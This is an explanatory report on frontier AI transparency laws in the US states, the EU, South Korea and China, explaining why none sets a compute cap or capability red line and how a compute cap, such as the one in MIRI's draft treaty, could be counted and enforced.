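# Why frontier AI transparency laws set no compute caps or capability red lines

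## What is a hard limit, and how does it differ from a disclosure duty?

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the government. California passed the first such law in the United States in September 2025, New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act places related duties on developers of large models. As of December 2026, these laws do not limit the computing power used to train a model or prohibit a model from having any particular ability.

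Frontier AI transparency laws consist mostly of disclosure duties, which require a developer to publish or report something but let the developer decide whether to go ahead. A hard limit forbids an act or a result, either outright or until an official gives permission, regardless of what the developer has disclosed. Scientists, campaigners and some legislators have asked for hard limits on frontier AI, particularly caps on training compute and bans on certain capabilities.

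Why do the laws lack hard limits, and does passing a disclosure law make a hard limit harder or easier to pass later? People who fear it will be harder usually have lock-in in mind, the process by which an early rule makes a different or stricter one harder to adopt. In the United States, this could happen through preemption, if a weak federal statute displaced stronger state laws. The more hopeful view is that a weak early rule is a stepping stone that builds the evidence and institutions a stricter rule needs.

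### Frontier models, training compute and safety frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, legislators usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's threshold is 10^26 operations, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about ten thousand years to reach California's threshold.

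Compute is a practical legal measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as a cloud provider, can check it. But it only roughly predicts what a model will be able to do, and it predicts how dangerous the model will be even less accurately.

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess and manage severe risks from their models. Most frameworks center on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", under which the developer takes certain precautions if tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's threshold for biology, for example, is a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve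 frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### Who decides, from the weakest rule to the strongest

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, and tests on an early version suggest, but do not prove, that the finished model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds. The rule the company works under determines what it must do next.

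Under a disclosure duty alone, a company can release a model once it has written up its risk assessment and published a summary, and nobody has to agree with its conclusions. The case for such a rule rests on what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a team led by Scott Singer, calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones leave the public exposed. The proposed solution is for companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government checks their claims. If a company admitted a biological weapons risk, journalists, customers and lawmakers would also learn of it, and some would press the company to delay the release, but the disclosure duty gives none of them the power to require a delay.

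A duty to follow one's own published plan goes further than a duty to disclose. California's law also includes this duty, requiring the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If the imaginary company's framework rules out releasing such a model without strong safeguards, then releasing it without them breaks the law and the state can sue. This is a real constraint, but the company wrote the threshold, runs the tests, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the plan.

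Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, is the best-known case of a rewrite. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its protections fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report and largely accept the company's reasoning that a developer that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. They also note that the old pledge had an escape clause in a footnote. Anthropic lists four more versions that took effect by 8 July. These changes did not necessarily alter the company's statutory duties, because Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations. But they show that a company can withdraw its own promise to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid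 slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

A stop order lets a regulator halt, restrict or withdraw a particular model. The imaginary company may still train and release its model by default. It has to stop only if the regulator learns of the test results, finds them serious enough and acts in time. This power therefore becomes a hard limit only when the regulator uses it.

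Most public bodies that test models lack the power to act on what they find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Eleven of the twenty had a body that evaluates models, and only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 that include emergency shutdowns. A developer could also sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends starting with such a contract, but holds that durable oversight needs a statute, because a laboratory facing a stop to years of work can withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work beyond the contract's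 reach.

Under an approval regime, a developer may not begin training or release a model until a public authority consents, so an official who does nothing has in effect refused. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the American regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as templates, and considers requiring approval at three points: before training, before the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and before customers get access over the internet. The argument for requiring approval before training, which goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), is that even before release, thieves can steal a model, staff can leak it, and the company can use it internally.

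Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), the imaginary company would first consult the regulator and prepare a plan for safe and secure training. Training would start once the regulator approved the plan. During training, the regulator would set the conditions for release, and the company would design experiments to show that the model meets them. With a warning sign about biological weapons on file, those experiments would have to address it, and the company would bear the burden of proof. Governments could introduce such a system in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a sequence in which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually may need permission. The first step is a disclosure duty, which would serve as a stepping stone toward requiring permission.

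A moratorium takes the decision away from case officers too. Lawmakers, or the parties to a treaty, temporarily ban a class of AI development, with a stated or implied condition for ending the ban. They might define the class by compute or by aim. Two aims that come up often are recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors that then do the same, and artificial superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks (legal definitions vary). If the imaginary run falls inside the class, it does not start. Reassuring test results would not exempt it, because the condition for ending the ban concerns the whole field. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty under which the ban may end once an international agency has compelling evidence that it is possible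 to build and deploy human-level and superintelligent AI safely.

The two rules at the top are compute caps and capability red lines. Neither expires on its own, and no one can grant permission to exceed them. A compute cap is an amount of compute that developers may not exceed, either in one training run or as a share of a developer's total. A capability red line is a ban on building or releasing a system that can do a specified thing. A cap at 10^26 would force the imaginary company to shrink its run to a fifth of the planned size, whatever the biology tests showed. A red line on help with biological weapons would apply whatever the size of the run, and the company would have to remove the ability, show that the model never had it, or abandon the model.

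With both compute caps and capability red lines, the legislature sets the limit in advance, but someone still has to measure whether it has been crossed. Whether a model can help to build a weapon is much more open to dispute than a count of operations, so whoever tests for a red line partly decides the outcome. Hard limits are attractive because nobody can bargain over the rule itself. A former frontier-lab researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called red lines on autonomous AI research "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of hard limits to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose premise is that some risks are intolerable and should be prohibited rather than carefully managed.

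This order ranks the rules by who decides, not by how much they restrict developers. A cap at 10^30 FLOP would stop nobody today, while a strict approval authority could refuse every application it received.

### Compute thresholds and compute caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. It does not forbid larger runs. People confuse it with a cap partly because both are measured in FLOP and partly because some writers call both "thresholds". Miotti's draft treaty, for example, has a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP, above which developers have to show that they follow rules on matters such as information security and outside audits. Its "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP is a cap, because states prohibit any system above it, for both civilian and military purposes.

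*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The thresholds in force, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California, only trigger duties. A developer that meets those duties may train a model using a thousand times the threshold compute.

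A disclosure threshold can work even if compute is a rough measure of risk. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but they argue that it should not by itself determine which protections a model needs, since some large models are harmless and some small ones are not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against feeding compute thresholds directly into high-stakes decisions. A harmless model caught by a filter has to undergo some testing and reporting, whereas one caught by a cap is unavailable to everyone. Scher and colleagues accept that the measure is imprecise but argue for a low cap, because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one, and a more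 accurate count of operations would not resolve that disagreement.

### Use bans and capability red lines

A use ban is also a hard limit, but it restricts conduct rather than the model itself. It prohibits applying AI to a specified purpose, whatever the model can do. Under a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the imaginary company may build and sell its model, and a person who asks it for a pathogen commits the offence. A capability red line would instead make it illegal for the company to release the model, even if every customer used it for vaccine research.

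People often use the phrase "red lines" without making this distinction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, applies it to "uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, which covers both kinds of rule. Schwab and colleagues separate the two because a tester can look for a capability before release, whereas the authorities can enforce a use ban only after somebody has misused the model. They also add another type, the outcome prohibition, which forbids a specified harmful result regardless of anyone's design or intent.

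When a model crosses a capability threshold in a company's safety framework, the company must normally add safeguards, and it may release the model once they are in place. These thresholds are also easy to mistake for red lines because they cover the same abilities.

Schwab and colleagues counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes in the laws, bills, strategies and guidance of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect, so a developer with worrying test results could not tell from the text whether its model had exceeded the limit.

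## Does any law in force contain a hard limit?

Some laws in force contain hard limits, but none of those limits is a compute cap or a capability red line. The European Union bans certain uses of AI and can force a model off its market. In practice, Chinese regulators decide which chatbots companies may release to the public. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export law to block foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. None of the six laws in the table limits how large a training run can be or makes it illegal to build or release a general-purpose model because of its capabilities.

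| Law and start date | Covers | Caps training? | Bans a capability? | Requires approval? | Allows a stop order? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500m | No | No | No | No | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | As California | No | No | No, but developers must file a statement | No | $1m, then $3m for repeats |
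| Illinois SB 315, January 2027 (filing) and January 2028 (framework, audit) | As California | No | No | No, but developers must file a statement | No | $1m, then $3m for repeats |
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models, August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | All general-purpose models; extra duties normally start above 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes, for the EU market | €15m or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher |
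| South Korea's AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Safety duties start at 10^26 | No | No | No | Only to end a breach of the Act | 30m won (about $20,000) |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Services open to the public in China, whatever their compute | No | No | In practice, before public launch | Yes, suspension of the service | Depends on other laws |

Of the three American laws, only California's has taken effect as of December 2026.

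### The American state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning.

The statute comes nearest to a red line in its definition of catastrophic risk. The full text, in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a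 human did it, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 uses that list to determine what a developer must write about, though a legislator who wanted capability red lines could also start from it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews both in its "decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". No provision specifies a test result that would prohibit release.

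The deadlines fit this reading. A developer must publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" releasing it, so officials may first see the risk assessment on launch day. Large developers send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the statute gives it no power to halt a model's development or release.

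A company can be fined for breaking its own framework as well as for failing to publish or report, but only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. The maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention such companies. The statute provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It leaves remedies under other laws intact, so a prosecutor could still try to stop a developer under a more general law.

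New York's law copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The definitions in the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write rules, and the statute specifically mentions further reporting and publication requirements but not limits on models.

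One section of the RAISE Act requires large developers to register, though its wording resembles a hard limit. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, but nothing about the model's abilities or the size of its training run. The section gives the office no ground for refusing a complete and true statement, so a developer can always meet the condition by filing and paying, and it still decides whether to train and release the model. If it does neither, the office can charge it $1,000 a day and the fees it owes, on top of any other penalty.

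Illinois has the same filing condition from January 2027 but requires renewal every year, while New York requires it every two years. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, and bars the developer from tying payment to the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

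An outside auditor now checks whether the company followed its framework, which closes part of the gap left by self-policing. But the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, so a company that faithfully followed a permissive framework would pass. If the auditor finds a serious departure, the report must describe it and may recommend improvements, and the attorney general can seek a fine. The audit clause does not let anyone suspend a release while the company fixes the problem.

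The three laws are similar by design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a single regulatory template that each state has adjusted, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same approach in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Cities cannot easily depart from it. In Illinois, only the state may regulate frontier models, and California overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco or Chicago would need a change in state law before it could ban very large training runs.

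### California's laws on outside evaluators

California enacted two more laws in this field, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for the state to designate "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organizations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the office website of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813.

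AB 1405 contains a prohibition, but it applies to auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 gives developers a list of approved auditors and does not restrict their freedom to train or release models.

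SB 813 could matter more in the long run, because certified bodies might judge models as well as paperwork. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analyzing an earlier draft, called these bodies "super-auditors" that could assess whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. But they would have no power to forbid a model that falls short of those requirements.

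Stricter rules may follow. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom issued an order in September 2026 reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024. In November, the Governor of California's office announced next steps in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), including the proposed emergency shutdowns mentioned earlier. The proposal does not yet give any official the power to order a shutdown.

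### The European Union's rules for models

The EU AI Act separates models from the products built on them. Its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model is in that class once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

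Providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The duty to mitigate goes further than the American state laws, which require a company to describe its mitigations and follow that description. In Europe, a provider that honestly documents a grave risk and does nothing about it breaks the law. However, the Act does not specify how much risk may remain, so it does not identify any model that nobody may release.

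The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the leading American developers signed at least the chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused. Under that chapter, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first reduce them, which may mean restricting the model, withdrawing it or never releasing it.

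On paper, this is a condition on development itself, so it applies earlier than any release rule. The signatory still decides whether its own risks are acceptable, as a developer does under California's law, but the Code requires it to use measurable criteria, leave a margin for error, and explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. A company that judged a risk unacceptable and went ahead would break its commitment, but one that sincerely judged the same risk acceptable could continue until the Commission stepped in.

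Of all these laws, the Act gives the Commission the clearest power to stop a model. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which for the largest developers is far more than any penalty in the American statutes.

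Article 93 therefore counts as a hard limit whenever the Commission uses it, so not every frontier AI law relies on disclosure alone. It still falls well short of a cap or a red line. The Commission has to build a case about one model at a time, after the provider has spent the money to train it. The remedy also applies only to the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere, or use the same computers to train a larger successor.

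### Europe's banned uses

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act apply without any official having to activate them. Since February 2025, the article has banned AI practices including harmful manipulation, social scoring, inferring employees' emotions at work, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaches of the chapter on models.

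The EU AI Act's prohibitions are hard limits, but most of them ban uses of AI rather than capabilities. For example, the ban on emotion recognition at work has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which would make no sense if the law banned the capability itself.

The Act's newest prohibition, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. This ban resembles a capability red line more closely than the earlier ones because it defines the forbidden product by its output, and a supplier can break the law by putting the product on the market before any customer has used it. It shows that legislators can ban an AI product based on what it does.

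Article 5's ban on nudification only partly resembles a capability red line. It governs finished systems that reach users, and the Act generally doesn't cover research and development before that point. A developer can therefore train an image model that is able to make nudified images and work out later how to keep customers from using that ability. A red line on biological weapons would have to apply earlier, because a model could be stolen or leaked before release. The harm from nudification is also easier to establish, because a regulator can recognize it by looking at the image.

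### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety provisions apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet further criteria in the government's decree. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, monitor for incidents and report to the science ministry. If a company breaks these rules, the minister can order it to stop or correct the violation, and it faces a fine of up to 30 million won if it defies the order. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

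The Korean order resembles a stop order, but it depends on a breach. If an operator has assessed its risks properly and filed the right documents, the minister has nothing to correct, however capable the model is. Article 93 of the EU Act gives the Commission more discretion, because a serious concern about the model can itself justify action.

China comes closest to an approval regime. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could shape opinion or mobilize people. That covers practically any popular chatbot. The filing is formally a registration, as in New York, but the Cyberspace Administration of China tests the service and can withhold its listing, and companies wait for the listing before they launch. Officials can also suspend a service that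 breaks the rules and does not correct the violation.

The clearance requirement is a hard limit on release, but its purpose differs from that of frontier laws elsewhere. The assessments focus on what the service says, above all on political content the state forbids, and a small model with a large audience needs clearance just as a very large one does. The Measures also exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without the Cyberspace Administration's permission. A rule meant to stop dangerous AI research would have to cover that training and internal use.

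### Federal policy in the United States

Congress has passed no frontier AI law comparable to those of the states. Federal policy comes mainly from the president. The central document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), which directs agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". This threshold is based on capability, whereas the state laws use compute.

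Crossing that threshold does not oblige a developer to do anything. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

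Some officials had earlier wanted more oversight and had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The article describes the final text as explicitly forbidding that approach, which is slightly too strong. Under section 3(c), the order itself creates no power to license, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws.

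On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to foreigners on Anthropic's staff. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

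Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing a copy of the letter that Reuters had seen, reports that the stated worry was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to both models. The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too, which is unsurprising because a company that sells access over the internet cannot easily establish every user's nationality.

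On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions by allowing a list of named organizations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He later withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

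The letter set a hard limit while it was in force. In effect, it was a stop order on two released models, with an approval requirement for foreign access. It was neither a compute cap nor a capability red line, because Anthropic could still train models of any size and the restriction depended on who might obtain the models. Another company's model with identical abilities needed no licence under the letter.

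Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is older than any frontier AI law. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) says this appears to be "a significant new application" of that statute. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented and treats as unresolved whether the government may control who merely uses a model. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none had to. The federal government therefore got two of the most capable frontier models switched off with a letter, although it has no statutory power to license such models as such. It is uncertain whether the courts would have upheld the decision, and the withdrawal removed the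 most obvious opportunity for them to rule on it.

### The claim, restated

The American state laws give the strongest support to the claim that no law in force contains a hard limit, because their texts are short and little depends on how officials apply them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not cap training compute, ban a capability, require an official's consent for training or release, or create a power to halt a model. Two of the three require a filing, but no company should have trouble meeting that requirement.

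Outside those states, the EU, South Korean and Chinese rules on general-purpose AI also set no compute cap or capability red line for models as of December 2026, but they do contain other limits. The EU bans some uses of AI and can have models withdrawn, South Korea can issue orders against violations, and China controls public launches. China is the least certain case because its regulators' unpublished decisions matter more than the wording of the Measures. The US Commerce Department has claimed the power under export law to block access to particular models, and it did not renounce that power when it withdrew the June letter.

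## How would a cap on training compute work?

A compute cap applies before anyone has built the model, so lawmakers have to base it on something they can know in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but their draft treaty would instead ban training above 10^24 FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody has thought to test for.

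Compute is easier to know in advance, and large amounts of it require specialised chips that very few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and ASML is the only company that sells the lithography machines used to print them.

More compute has also generally, though not always, meant a more capable model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4, which xAI pretrained on more data than any earlier model, was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

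### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of a standard language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads in training, counting repeats. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the EU's threshold.

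*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) applies the formula to BERT-large, an older language model with about 303 million parameters, and gets 6 × 10^18 FLOP for training on 3.3 billion tokens, which is about two million times less.

An inspector who distrusts the developer's figures can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve (their utilisation) and the time they ran. In *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, the main stage of training (pretraining) took 235,000 hours on A100 chips, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second but averaged 21 percent of that. That comes to about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 5.7 × 10^22 with the later stages. Assuming full speed would give a figure nearly five times too high, so chip records alone give only an upper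 limit.

By the same arithmetic, a large company could break a low cap within hours. Suppose it runs 100,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (roughly an Nvidia H100). Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in about 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A run using all of it at the same utilisation would pass 10^24 in under half an hour. Reports filed afterwards would come too late to prevent a breach, so a low cap needs either permission before large runs or continuous monitoring of the chips.

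A cap on each training run also doesn't limit the total compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, and that one million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If the cap were set at that scale, a company could keep repeating the largest legal run with different methods until it found a better method. A cap on research compute, which legislators proposed in 2026 alongside a pause above 10^25 FLOP, would apply to those experiments.

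### How many models would a cap catch?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. Only two of the 33 had a numerical estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. A cap at 10^24 would be far more disruptive, because 50 to 100 models were already above that level in mid-2025, by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

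Many of these figures are rough estimates. When a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch estimated training compute from the model's test scores. For models whose compute is known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to track a trend, but not to disprove a company's claim that it stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To enforce a cap, officials would need the developer's own records or access to its chips.

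### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a decades-long halt. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the system day to day.

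Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to show the technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. If the partly trained model showed worrying abilities, the technical body could pause the run. The compute count would be the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower it by changing the precision of its chips' arithmetic.

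A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is any training after the main stage. It exists because many models from before the agreement would already have been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

The cap would not work if countries could hide their chips, so each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because, even on optimistic assumptions about efficiency, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but think sites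 with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

Inspectors would then have to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model for its users). With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow network cables may be able to serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also measure power use and heat, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips that can reliably report their own use, even when a government is trying to cheat, are probably two to five years away by the draft's estimate, so people would do much of the checking at first.

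The agreement would also restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. The responses to suspected cheating would be inspections at 24 hours' notice, then sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the hardware.

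Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are guesses and that no government is currently willing to sign. They say the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets, and create surveillance tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. It also depends on advanced AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips.

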